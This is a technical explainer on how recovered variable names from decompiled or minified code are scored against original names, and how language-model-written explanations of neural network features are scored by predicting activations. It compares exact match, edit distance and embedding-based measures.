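# Scoring recovered variable names and scoring explanations of neural network features

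## What a variable name and a feature explanation are scored against

Variable name recovery means guessing what a programmer called the variables in a program from the compiled version alone. Security researchers do this mainly to read malware and find vulnerabilities. In automated interpretability, researchers have a language model write short descriptions of what the parts inside a neural network respond to. Both tasks produce far more short texts than people could check by hand, so both fields rely on automatic scores. Researchers score a recovered name by comparing it with the name the programmer chose. A description of part of a network usually has no original to match, so they score it by how well a reader can use it to predict when that part becomes active.

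### What compilation removes

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. The compiler drops comments and names because the processor doesn't need them. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a renaming tool of the same name, also lists user-defined types and idiomatic structure among the losses. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, adds the boundaries between functions. Some of this information can't be recovered with certainty by any tool. For example, *DIRE* gives a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compile to the same instructions, so it's impossible to tell from the instructions which one the programmer wrote.

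A decompiler works in the opposite direction. It translates the instructions into assembly, a readable notation for them, and then into an intermediate form from which it infers variables, types and control flow. Finally, it prints code that resembles C. Where the source had a name such as `size`, two widely used decompilers, Hex-Rays and Ghidra, print placeholders such as `v1` and `local_1c` respectively. The `1c` marks a position on the stack, the memory in which a function keeps its working values.

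DIRE takes decompiler output and suggests a name for each placeholder. It depends on the fact that programmers often write similar code and use the same names in similar places, so a model that has seen enough code can learn which names go where.

### Making the answer key

To score a suggestion, researchers need the original name, and a binary from an unknown source does not contain it. They therefore build their own binaries from public source code. On request, a compiler will add debugging information to a binary, commonly in a format called DWARF, which records the names and types of variables. Lacomis and colleagues proceed as follows:

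1. They compile C projects from GitHub with debugging information.
2. They decompile the results. The decompiler reads the debugging information and prints the programmers' names.
3. They remove the debugging information, which leaves stripped binaries, and decompile again. This time the output has placeholders.
4. They match each placeholder in the second output with a name in the first.

The last step, matching variables between the two versions, is hard because the decompiler uses debugging information for more than names. In one example, the stripped version decompiles to a `while` loop over `v1` and `v2`, and the version with debugging information to a `for` loop over `i` and `z`. An earlier method that aligned such outputs by heuristics got only 72.8% of variable names right. Lacomis and colleagues instead use the instructions, which are the same with or without debugging information.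 They give each variable a signature, the set of addresses of all instructions that use it. In the example, `v1` and `i` both have the signature {492, 49E, 4A1, 4A5}, and `v2` and `z` both have {49E}, so `v1` matches `i` and `v2` matches `z`. The instruction at 49E adds one variable to the other and so belongs to both signatures, which is why one shared address is not enough to match two variables. In the rare cases where two variables have identical signatures, the method assigns no name.

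*REBENCH* (Won, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built with Ghidra, matches variables by their location in memory. It records the name and type of the variable at each byte of a function's stack, so a four-byte integer fills four entries. It then looks up each placeholder from the stripped version by its stack position. This method still works when the decompiler splits a structure into separate variables, which is common. In the paper's example, the programmer had grouped three values in one structure, `val`, but without debugging information the decompiler showed three unrelated variables, `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14`.

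Won and colleagues reject two easier approaches. Some earlier work gave models code decompiled with debugging information, which preserves structure that an analyst of a real stripped binary would not have. The other approach takes the list of variables straight from DWARF, but decompilers often produce more or fewer variables than the source contained, so a model would have to supply names for a layout it is not shown.

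Variables that the decompiler adds have no original name to score against. For example, a decompiler commonly turns `return (x + 5);` into three statements with a temporary variable `v1` that the programmer never wrote. Naming it `sum` would probably help a reader and naming it `filename` would mislead one, but scoring can't distinguish the two without a reference name. DIRE suggests names for all variables, but Lacomis and colleagues score only those that have a reference name. The median function in DIRE's data has five variables, three of them with an original name, so a sizeable share of the names an analyst would see goes unscored.

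Reference names can also come from an obfuscator's records instead of debugging information. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, work on Java programs whose names an obfuscator has replaced with meaningless ones, and take the originals from its private record of the replacements. The record gives every class, method and field its own identifier, which distinguishes those that share a name. In one program, two different methods that occur in the same few lines were both originally named `registerGoals` and both renamed `i`.

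At the other extreme, *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) compares the names in the original and decompiled code without matching individual variables. It divides the number of names they have in common by the number in the original. If the original has `count`, `buffer` and `total`, and the decompiled code has `count`, `buf` and `total`, the score is 2/3. The score would still be 2/3 if the tool attached `count` and `total` to the wrong variables.

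The short function `file_mmap`, an example from Lacomis and colleagues, shows how suggested names compare with reference names. It receives two numbers, `V1` and `V2`, passes them to the system call `mmap`, which maps a file into memory, and stores the result in `V3`. If the call fails, the function prints an error and exits. For these three variables, DIRE suggested `fd` (for file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file), `size` and `buf`. The programmer had written `fd`, `size` and `ret`.

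The first two suggestions match. The third, `buf`, does not, because the answer key contains the programmer's name, `ret`. But `buf`, short for buffer, describes the value fairly well, since `mmap` returns the address of an area of memory that the program can read or write. `ret`, a usual abbreviation for "return value", indicates only where the value came from. Lacomis and colleagues call the suggestion "not entirely misleading", which seems too modest, since someone new to the function would arguably learn more from `buf`. The set-based measure would skip this variable because it leaves out a list of very common names, including `ret` and `fd`.

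### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for each token. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI announced the release of explanations for all 307,200 GPT-2 neurons in a summary with the same title.

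Neurons are awkward things to explain, because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activity in other units. In the version of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the SAE takes the list of numbers *x* that the model has computed at a token and calculates

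z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices and b_pre is a list of offsets. TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise the squared distance between *x* and the reconstruction *x̂*. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that this feature contributes to the model's activity. TopK leaves only a few features active at any token, and researchers hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing.

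Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Training doesn't label the features, and no team of people could read through them all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that uses language models to explain features. They run ten million tokens of text through the model under study and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they then give a language model, the explainer, forty passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and it writes a short explanation. For a feature active in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the explainer described prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

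A second language model, the scorer, receives the explanation and further passages without their activations, and predicts where the feature is active. The model under study does not write or judge explanations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call it the "subject model" in *Automated Interpretability*, notes for a university class. The same model can serve as both explainer and scorer. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, used Llama 3 70B for both roles in most of the experiments in its 2024 post on the topic.

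### A reference text or a prediction

A programmer named the variables in a compiled program, but no one named the features of a neural network, so an explanation of a feature usually has no reference text. Researchers can instead run any text through the model and record the feature's activations. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard test as whether the explanation enables another language model to predict activations on new text. In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts an activation value for every token. In detection, it only has to tell active passages from inactive ones, and in fuzzing, correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones.

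One of EleutherAI's researchers wrote explanations for 35 features, and the group tested them in the same way as the machine-written ones. A study of variable names would instead have used the human-written names as the correct answers.

Two feature explanations with no words in common can earn the same score if they lead the scorer to the same predictions, whereas a recovered variable name such as `buf` is compared with the spelling or meaning of the original name, `ret`. Checking whether two names are identical takes no judgement, but an explanation's score also depends on the scorer's ability, because a weak scorer can misapply a good explanation and lower its score.

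Both measures are also indirect. Abusabha and Hwang call similarity to a reference a convenient proxy for the quality of decompiled code that need not imply correctness or readability. Predicting activations tests only what a neuron or feature responds to, not what effect it then has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" predicts the activations equally well in either case.

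### The "stop" feature, precision and recall

EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier, a rule that sorts text by whether the feature is active. Its example is a feature active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explainer might say the feature is active on every "stop", which is too broad, or only on "stop" after "don't", which is too narrow. The example goes back to the "don't stop" neuron. According to the credits of Bills and colleagues' paper, Leo Gao discovered this neuron and first noticed that explanations were overly broad. Gao and colleagues later described it with "can't stop" instead of "won't stop" as the second phrase.

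Two quantities separate the errors. Precision is the share of the predicted cases in which the feature really is active. Recall is the share of the really active cases that the explanation predicts:

precision = (cases predicted active and really active) / (all cases predicted active)

recall = (cases predicted active and really active) / (all cases really active)

Suppose a collection of texts contains the word "stop" a hundred times: six after "don't", four after "won't" and ninety elsewhere. The feature is then active ten times.

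| Explanation | Predicted active | Of these, really active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" anywhere | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies the same two-part standard to neurons. A neuron should activate on "all and only" the texts that its explanation picks out. The explanation's precision falls if the neuron stays inactive on some of those texts, and its recall falls if the neuron activates on other texts.

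To measure recall, a researcher needs only the ten cases in which the feature is active. Measuring precision also requires the ninety ordinary uses of "stop". If the test set contains none of them and its inactive passages are about something else, the broad explanation scores 1.00 on both recall and precision.

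## Exact match and edit distance for variable names

Exact match is the share of variables whose predicted name is identical to the reference name. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Recovering Variable Names for Minified Code with Usage Contexts*, count each variable as a hit if the two names agree and as a miss otherwise:

exact match = hits / (hits + misses)

If the programmer wrote `buffer`, exact match counts both `buf` and `filename` as misses. Some versions are slightly looser. *Neural Variable Name Repair* (Bagade, Baraya and colleagues, 2025) ignores capitalization, and *REFORGE* (2026), a benchmark for naming functions, also ignores differences in separators, so `fileName` matches `file_name`. The choice of which variables to count can change the score much more than these adjustments.

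### Which variables count

Websites usually send their JavaScript in minified form, with short, meaningless names in place of the programmer's, so that it downloads faster. A minifier replaces only local names, because changing global names could break the program.

Bavishi, Pradel and Sen (2018), in *CONTEXT2NAME*, ran three recovery tools on the same 33,229 files and computed accuracy in four ways. They counted either local names only or all names, and either each variable once or every use of it. For comparison, they added a tool that predicts nothing.

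| What counts | Context2Name | JSNice | JSNaughty | JSNaughty, no time limit | No predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local names, once each | 47.5% | 48.3% | 39.4% | 55.3% | 0.0% |
| Local names, every use | 49.8% | 55.3% | 41.3% | 59.2% | 0.0% |
| All names, once each | 55.4% | 56.0% | 47.7% | 61.9% | 15.0% |
| All names, every use | 58.1% | 62.6% | 49.3% | 65.8% | 16.4% |

The tool that predicts nothing scores 15.0% or 16.4% because the global names were never missing. Every other tool gets the same gift. If *b* is the share of global names, then

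accuracy on all names = *b* + (1 − *b*) × accuracy on local names

If each name is counted once, this gives 0.150 + 0.850 × 0.475 = 0.554 for Context2Name. Including global names therefore raises every score and narrows the gaps between tools. Tran and colleagues' own tool, JSNeat, scores 69.1% on local variables and 75.8% on all variables, and its lead over JSNice shrinks from 27.5 to 21.3 points.

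Counting every use gives more weight to variables that occur often. On local names, JSNice leads Context2Name by 0.8 points if each name counts once and by 5.5 points if each use counts. The gap probably widens because Context2Name takes context from only the first five uses of a variable. More context seems to help in general. JSNeat recovers 58.5% of variables with a single link to a method or field, and 69.8% of those with more than five.

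Bavishi and colleagues stopped each tool after ten minutes on a file and counted every name in an unfinished file as a miss. Only JSNaughty was slow enough for this to matter. It ranks last of the three tools with the limit and first without it. A one-minute limit would have cut its score on local names to 8.9%.

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same tool. In Tran and colleagues' test, JSNice gets about 41.6% of local names right and JSNaughty 48.3%, but JSNice scores higher than JSNaughty under Bavishi and colleagues' time limit. JSNeat's 69.1% comes from one random sample of 2,000 test files. When Tran and colleagues split their collection into ten parts and tested on each in turn, JSNeat averaged 62.9%.

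### DIRE's 74.3%

The score for decompiled code also depends on how researchers treat variables that the decompiler added. Lacomis and colleagues leave them out because they have no reference name. In a typical function of five variables, two of them added by the decompiler, DIRE scores 67% if it matches two of the three reference names. It would score 40% if the added variables counted as misses and 80% if they counted as hits.

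On the variables that do count, DIRE's exact match is 74.3%. Lacomis and colleagues obtained this figure as follows:

1. They collected 164,632 different binaries compiled from C projects on GitHub, containing 3,195,962 functions.
2. They dropped functions with no variable to rename and, for practical reasons, functions whose syntax tree (the decompiler's internal outline of the code) had more than 300 nodes. This left 1,259,935 functions, 39% of the total.
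3. They divided the functions at random into training, development and test sets in the ratio 80:10:10, keeping all functions from one binary in the same set.
4. They trained DIRE on the first set and compared its top suggestion with the reference name for each variable in the test set.

Their previous model had recovered 12.7% of names on its own test data. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that a later tool, VarBERT, recovered up to 84.15%.

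The 74.3% is an average over functions that also occur in the training set and functions that don't, and DIRE does far better on functions it saw in training. The figure also applies only to code compiled without optimisation, which is when a compiler rewrites a program to make it faster or smaller. Optimised code is harder to decompile into something like the source. Won and colleagues measured name recovery by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at several levels of optimisation. On 64-bit x86 code, the F1 of the language model Qwen2.5 dropped from 0.21 without optimisation to 0.05 at the lowest level of optimisation, and WizardCoder's dropped from 0.20 to 0.04. Two weaker models scored below 0.05 throughout. DIRE might lose less, since it is a different model and works from a different decompiler's output, but Lacomis and colleagues did not test it on optimised code.

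### Short and frequent names

An average over all variables also hides large differences between names. Lacomis and colleagues list what DIRE most often predicted for four reference names, in functions that did not occur in the training set:

| Reference name | Most frequent predictions |
|---|---|
| `len` | `len` 60%, `n` 6%, `size` 5%, `length` 1%, `l` 1% |
| `value` | `value` 28%, `data` 7%, `val` 3%, `name` 3%, `key` 2% |
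| `new_node` | `node` 48%, `child` 31%, `treea` 0.3%, `tree` 0.3%, `root` 0.3% |
| `bytes_read` | `size` 38%, `bytes_read` 13%, `len` 13%, `cmd_code` 13%, `read` 13% |

DIRE recovers `len` in 60% of cases and `bytes_read` in 13%. For `new_node`, the right name isn't among the five most common predictions, so exact match is close to zero, even though almost half of its predictions are `node`, which is a sensible name. The percentages for `bytes_read` probably come from very little data, since they match what eight occurrences would produce if `size` were predicted three times and each of the other names once.

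Long names are harder partly because DIRE predicts a name piece by piece and then predicts an end marker, so `destAddr` takes three steps (`dest`, `Addr` and the marker). The probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities at each step, and one wrong piece makes the whole name a miss. If each step had a 0.8 chance of being right, a one-piece name would be right with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and a two-piece name with probability 0.8³ = 0.51.

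In Bavishi and colleagues' training files, the 1,000 most common names make up 0.4% of distinct names but cover 63% of local variables. A tool could in principle score about 63% on similar files using only those names. But a rare name such as `bytes_read` is usually more informative to an analyst than a common one such as `len`.

A tool can get most of its score from common names alone, but it still has to work out from the code which one belongs where. Bagade and colleagues hid one variable name in each of 200 C++ functions and asked Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model, to supply it. Without examples or further training, the model tended to suggest `data`, `value` or `list` even where the code supported a more specific name, and it matched only 6.1% of the names.

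### Leaving out common names

One remedy is to remove the easy names before scoring. For its set-based measure, *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* drops names such as `i`, `j`, `k`, `ret`, `tmp`, `n`, `fd` and `len` from both the original and the decompiled code. A tool then gains nothing by calling a loop counter `i`, which almost any tool or programmer would do. The filter also suits a measure that doesn't match individual variables, since two programs will often share an `i` or a `tmp` by coincidence.

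But some common names are informative. Knowing that a number is a file descriptor, `fd`, or a length, `len`, helps an analyst understand the code, and the filter gives no credit for recovering these names. In the `file_mmap` example, the filter would leave only `size` of the three reference names, and DIRE's score would rise from 2/3 to 1.

The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. `len` is on the list, while `count` and `total`, which seem no more specific, appear in the paper's own worked example as names worth scoring. The measure also divides only by the number of names in the original, so extra names don't lower the score. A decompiled program with thirty variable names, including `count`, `buffer` and `total`, gets a perfect score against an original that has just those three. Reporting exact match separately for common and rare names would keep every name and still show whether a tool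 depends on the easy ones.

### Character error rate

Lacomis and colleagues point out that `file_name`, `fname` and `filename` can be equally acceptable names for the same variable, and that exact match can't recognise this. They therefore also report the character error rate (CER), which gives partial credit for similar spelling:

CER = edit distance(predicted name, reference name) / length of the reference name

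The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. A perfect prediction has a CER of 0, and lower is better. For the three file names, the results are:

| Reference name | `file_name` predicted | `fname` predicted | `filename` predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file_name` | 0 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| `fname` | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
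| `filename` | 1/8 = 0.13 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 0 |

CER gives partial credit where exact match gives none, but the amount depends on which name the programmer chose. Predicting `fname` for `file_name` gives a CER of 0.44, while predicting `file_name` for `fname` gives 0.80. The edit distance is four in both cases, but CER divides it by the length of the original name.

A more serious problem is that similar spelling doesn't imply similar meaning. If the reference name is `input_size` and a tool predicts `output_size`, changing `in` to `out` takes two substitutions and one insertion, so the CER is 3/10 = 0.30. If the reference name is `length` and the tool predicts `len`, three letters are missing, so the CER is 3/6 = 0.50. TheOK abbreviation `len` therefore scores worse than `output_size`, which would mislead an analyst about the direction of data flow. Exact match at least counts both as misses.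 Embedding similarity is meant to distinguish such cases by comparing the meanings of the names.

CER also has no upper limit. If the reference name is `n` and the tool predicts `count`, the CER is 4/1 = 4. Predicting `size` for `len` gives a CER of 4/3, or about 1.33. An empty prediction always has a CER of 1, because every character of the reference name has to be inserted. A reasonable synonym can therefore score worse than no name.

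DIRE's overall CER is 28.3%, all of it from the 25.7% of variables that DIRE missed, since exact matches have a CER of zero. If the overall CER is a plain average over variables, the misses have an average CER of 28.3/25.7 = 1.10, slightly above the 1.00 for an empty suggestion. DIRE would then have had a better CER if it had suggested nothing wherever it was wrong. Either most misses are spelled quite differently from the reference name, or a few very short reference names raise the average. Either way, the CER doesn't measure how many of the misses were acceptable names.

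### When a miss is an error

Some suggested names that fail exact match aren't errors. In one function, the programmer named a variable `filename`, and a version of DIRE that used only the syntax tree suggested `fname`. Exact match gives `fname` a 0, the same score as a name that has nothing to do with files.

Bavishi and colleagues call exact match a lower bound on a tool's effectiveness, since a name that differs from the original may be just as good or better. In their own example, though, the one miss looks like a real error. Context2Name recovered five of six names in a function that sends a web request, and for the sixth it suggested `response` where the programmer had written `callback`. Bavishi and colleagues describe the two names as very similar in spirit, but the variable holds a function that the program calls once the response has arrived, so the recovered code contains the odd-looking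 line `response(req.responseText)`. As Bagade and colleagues note, some original names are also generic or inconsistent, and a tool that reproduces a poor name gets full credit for it. Exact match is therefore a lower bound on how often a tool suggests good names only if the programmers' names were good.

Experiments with people give an idea of how many misses to expect from a competent namer. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, described programming tasks to 234 developers and students and asked them to name the variables and functions involved. From the share *p*ᵢ of people who chose each name, they estimated the probability that two people would choose the same one:

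P(same name) = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²

For a data structure representing a maze, 28 of 35 people gave the same name and the other seven each gave a different one. The probability that two randomly drawn people gave the same name is therefore (28/35)² + 7 × (1/35)² = 0.646, the highest in the study. The median was only 6.9%, even after Feitelson and colleagues had standardized case and separators and corrected spelling mistakes. The formula slightly overstates agreement because it includes the chance of drawing the same person twice, which adds about two percentage points when a question has about 50 answers.

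The result also holds when the task isn't described in words. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024) gave people working code in which single letters replaced the variable names, and found a median of 6.0% over 35 variables. This is much closer to what a recovery tool receives than a verbal description is. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) reports a median of 4.9%.

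People who choose different names often have the same thing in mind. One constant in Alpern and colleagues' experiment held the number of points for a correct quiz answer. Seventy people gave it 38 different names, among them `correct_answer_score`, `points_per_question` and `pts_per_ans`, but 95% of the names included the idea of a score or points. People also tend to understand names they wouldn't have chosen. When Feitelson and colleagues asked what a function called `arrangeFilesByName` does, 98 of 100 people agreed that it sorts a list of files.

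A low exact match is therefore weak evidence of bad naming. The language models tested in *REFORGE* matched between 1.9% and 7.1% of function names. For the five functions that Feitelson and colleagues described in Hebrew to avoid suggesting English words, the estimated chance that two people would choose the same name ranged from 2.4% to 9.4%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model could score this low with names that a human reader would accept.

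DIRE's 74.3% is far above the rate at which people agree, partly because real code is full of conventional names. Alpern and colleagues note that it contains many more single-letter names than their participants produced, such as `i` for a loop index, but they didn't ask participants to name loop indices. Another reason is that a trained tool can learn the habits of particular projects, or the code itself, which a person seeing a function for the first time can't.

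### The case for exact match

Still, exact match has practical advantages over its alternatives. It takes one line of code to compute and needs no human judges. It also doesn't depend on a second language model, which could change old results if it were replaced by a newer version. Two teams with the same predictions and the same counting rules will get the same number. A match is also hard to dispute, especially on a long name, because a tool that produces `bytes_read` for unfamiliar code has very probably identified what the variable holds.

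Bagade and colleagues still use exact match, alongside embedding similarity and a looser version that counts a hit if any of the tool's top five suggestions matches. After further training on about 31,000 functions, their model's exact match rose from 6.1% to 43.1%, and its top-five score reached 50.2%. The biases described above would not easily explain a gain that large, because both versions of the model were tested on the same 200 functions.

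Because exact match is a simple count, readers can also check it. With 200 functions and one variable in each, a score of 43.1% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. When Bagade and colleagues added a second model to reorder the suggestions, exact match rose to 46.0%, a gain of 2.9 points that could easily be due to chance. The published 43.1% may be an average over several runs, since 43.1% of 200 is 86.2, which isn't a whole number.

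## Semantic similarity between names

Exact match and the character error rate both penalise `size` as a name for a variable that the programmer called `length`, even though it is a reasonable choice. Researchers can give credit for such synonyms by comparing either the words in the two names or the vectors that a language model assigns to them.

### Overlap of name parts

Queyrut and colleagues, in their study of obfuscated Java programs, first split every name into parts. They cut at underscores, at changes of case and between letters and digits, and put everything in lower case, so `personName` becomes `person` and `name`. The simplest measures then count the parts that two names share:

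precision = shared parts / parts in the predicted name

recall = shared parts / parts in the reference name

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* lists the names that Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, suggested for a decompiled function that counts vowels. The programmer had written `text`, `count`, `i` and `c`, and the model suggested `str_ptr`, `vowelCount`, `index` and `currentChar`. All four suggestions are reasonable, but none matches exactly. For `vowelCount`, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3. The other three share no part with their reference names and score 0.

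Queyrut and colleagues report two relatives of this measure. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared parts by the number of distinct parts across both names, which gives 1/2 for `vowelCount`. For any single pair it equals F1/(2 − F1), so it ranks two predictions in the same order as F1. ROUGE-L also accounts for order, by replacing the number of shared parts in F1 with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of parts that appears in both names in the same order, with or without gaps. *VarCLR* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why order can matter: `idx_to_word` and `word_to_idx` have the same parts but opposite meanings.

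| Reference name | Predicted name | Name-part F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `new_node` | `node` | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| `input_size` | `output_size` | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `word_to_idx` | `idx_to_word` | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| `file_name` | `filename` | 0 | 0 |
| `length` | `size` | 0 | 0 |

Both measures give sensible credit to `node`, DIRE's most frequent prediction for `new_node`. But `output_size` gets half credit for `input_size`, and `filename` gets none because it has no underscore or capital letter to split it at. Synonyms also score 0 unless they share a word with the reference name.

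### Comparing vectors instead of words

A language model can turn a word or a name into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that words with related uses tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v* measures how similar their directions are:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

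BERTScore applies the cosine to pieces of a name. Queyrut and colleagues join the parts of each name with spaces and feed the result to DeBERTa, a language model that assigns a vector to every token. The model sees the rest of the name but not the Java code around it. If the predicted name has *p* tokens with vectors *a*₁, …, *a*ₚ and the reference name has *q* tokens with vectors *b*₁, …, *b*_q, then

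precision = (1/*p*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ)

recall = (1/*q*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ)

and BERTScore F1 combines them as before. Suppose the reference name is `buffer_length`, the prediction is `size`, and `size` has a cosine of 0.7 with `length` and 0.4 with `buffer`. (These cosines are made up for illustration.) Precision is then 0.7, because `size` takes its best match. Recall is (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55, because `buffer` also needs a match and finds only a poor one. F1 is 0.62, where the name-part measures would give 0.

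Embedding similarity is simpler. A model assigns one vector to each whole name, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two names' vectors. Queyrut and colleagues use UniXcoder, a model trained on code, and call the result SemSim.

The study compared three language models with four older tools on code from 51 Java projects. The table shows some of the results in percent. In these results, DeepSeek, the strongest of the language models, had the enclosing class and the methods directly before and after in the call chain as context, while Qwen had only the method itself.

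| Tool | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 | BERTScore F1 | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, most context | 16.42 | 34.61 | 60.44 | 81.49 |
| Qwen, method only | 5.67 | 17.79 | 53.07 | 77.95 |
| Isobe–Tamada | 5.25 | 5.25 | 48.69 | 99.73 |
| DeGuard | 1.14 | 4.35 | 39.31 | 82.97 |
| Anti-ProGuard | 0.00 | 1.11 | 44.60 | 67.58 |

Embedding similarity ranks DeGuard, which got about one name in a hundred right, above DeepSeek. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the averages for the older tools leave out methods for which they suggested nothing, and Queyrut and colleagues had to rebuild DeGuard themselves. But Anti-ProGuard still scored 67.58, even though its suggestions never matched the original name and hardly ever shared a word with it. BERTScore has a similar problem because it pairs each token with its closest match, however poor, so even a very bad prediction scores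 far above zero.

The strangest embedding similarity score is 99.73, for the Isobe–Tamada method, which predicts only the verb at the start of a method name. Queyrut and colleagues explain that the verb carries much of the meaning, so `validate` can score highly against `validateConfiguration`. Their other results don't fit this explanation. Such a prediction would get a Jaccard similarity of 1/2 and a ROUGE-L F1 of 2/3, which would raise both averages above exact match. But exact match, Jaccard and ROUGE-L all average 5.25%, so practically every wrong prediction had no part in common with the reference name. These wrong predictions must still have averaged about 99.7 on embedding similarity, which looks more like an artefact of the embedding or a mistake in the calculation than a sign of good names.

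High floors also make changes in scores hard to interpret. In a further test, Qwen and a third model, OLMo, had to find the obfuscated names before replacing them. ROUGE-L F1 fell by about half, but BERTScore F1 fell by only 10 to 16%. Queyrut and colleagues take this to mean that the new names often kept their general meaning. They may be right, but a name that changes from right to entirely wrong loses all of its ROUGE-L score and perhaps only half of its BERTScore, so the same pattern could appear even if the new names kept none of the meaning.

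### Similar names and related names

Two names can also have a high cosine because they are associated, even if they mean different things. Programmers expect to see `rows` and `columns` near each other, but swapping them would break a program or mislead its reader. In *IdBench*, Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel (2019) call two names related if they are associated in any way, including as opposites, and similar only if one could replace the other without changing the meaning. A score for recovered names should reward similarity in this sense.

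To find out how well automatic measures separate the two, Wainakh and colleagues collected ratings from 500 developers:

1. They chose 300 pairs of names from 50,000 JavaScript files. Random pairs would almost all have been unrelated, so they picked most pairs from different ranges of similarity according to two existing embeddings, and added some synonyms by hand.
2. They showed each pair to at least ten developers, who rated on five-point scales how related the names were and whether one could substitute for the other.
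3. In a separate survey, they blanked out a name in a few lines of code and asked which of the two names fitted better. If developers chose both equally often, the names counted as similar in context.
4. They removed unreliable raters and pairs on which the surveys disagreed, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

| Names | Related | Similar | Similar in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| `substr`, `substring` | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
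| `reset`, `clear` | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| `count`, `total` | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| `setMinutes`, `setSeconds` | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| `rows`, `columns` | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| `miny`, `ypos` | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Developers find `rows` and `columns` slightly more related than `count` and `total`, but they consider only `count` and `total` interchangeable. Some developers thought `miny` and `ypos` might be interchangeable when they saw the names alone, but almost none did when they saw the names in code.

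Wainakh and colleagues then scored the same pairs with two spelling-based measures and five embeddings, and computed each measure's Spearman rank correlation with the ratings, which is 1 if the measure ranks the pairs as the developers did and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The best embedding, a version of FastText, reached 0.74 for relatedness but only 0.35 to 0.38 for similarity, depending on how strictly the researchers had cleaned the ratings. Plain edit distance reached up to 0.32 for similarity. The developers' agreement with one another on similarity was between 0.51 and 0.62. That is a different statistic, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that noisy ratings don't fully explain the low correlations.

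The errors arise because embeddings of this kind give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings, as opposites do. A loop that finds the smallest value in a list is nearly the same as one that finds the largest. Both embeddings that Wainakh and colleagues examined in detail placed `maxText` closer to `minText` than any other name in the collection. Embeddings also handled abbreviations poorly. On pairs such as `cfg` and `conf`, more than half of the correlations were negative, although each of these special groups contained at most 22 pairs. Decompiled C is full of abbreviations, so this weakness could matter more there than in JavaScript.

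Singular and plural names are another difficult case. FastText gives `substr` and `substrs` very similar vectors. In *Identifier Name Similarities*, Wong, Abe and colleagues (2025) found a Java project where `agentName` holds one string and `agentNames` holds a set of strings. They also found `db` and `conn` both used for a database connection. Without the surrounding code, a measure is unlikely to treat `agentName` and `agentNames` as different and `db` and `conn` as equivalent.

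### An embedding trained on renamed variables

Chen and colleagues built VarCLR to measure similarity in the strict sense. They needed pairs of interchangeable names, so they collected 66,855 pairs of old and new variable names from the editing history of 568 C# projects. They used only edits of fewer than six lines, because a variable renamed in such a small edit probably keeps its meaning.

Training works on a batch of *K* pairs at a time. Let *q*ᵢ be the vector of the old name in pair *i* and *k*ᵢ the vector of the new name, both scaled to length 1, so that their product is the cosine. The model adjusts its vectors to reduce

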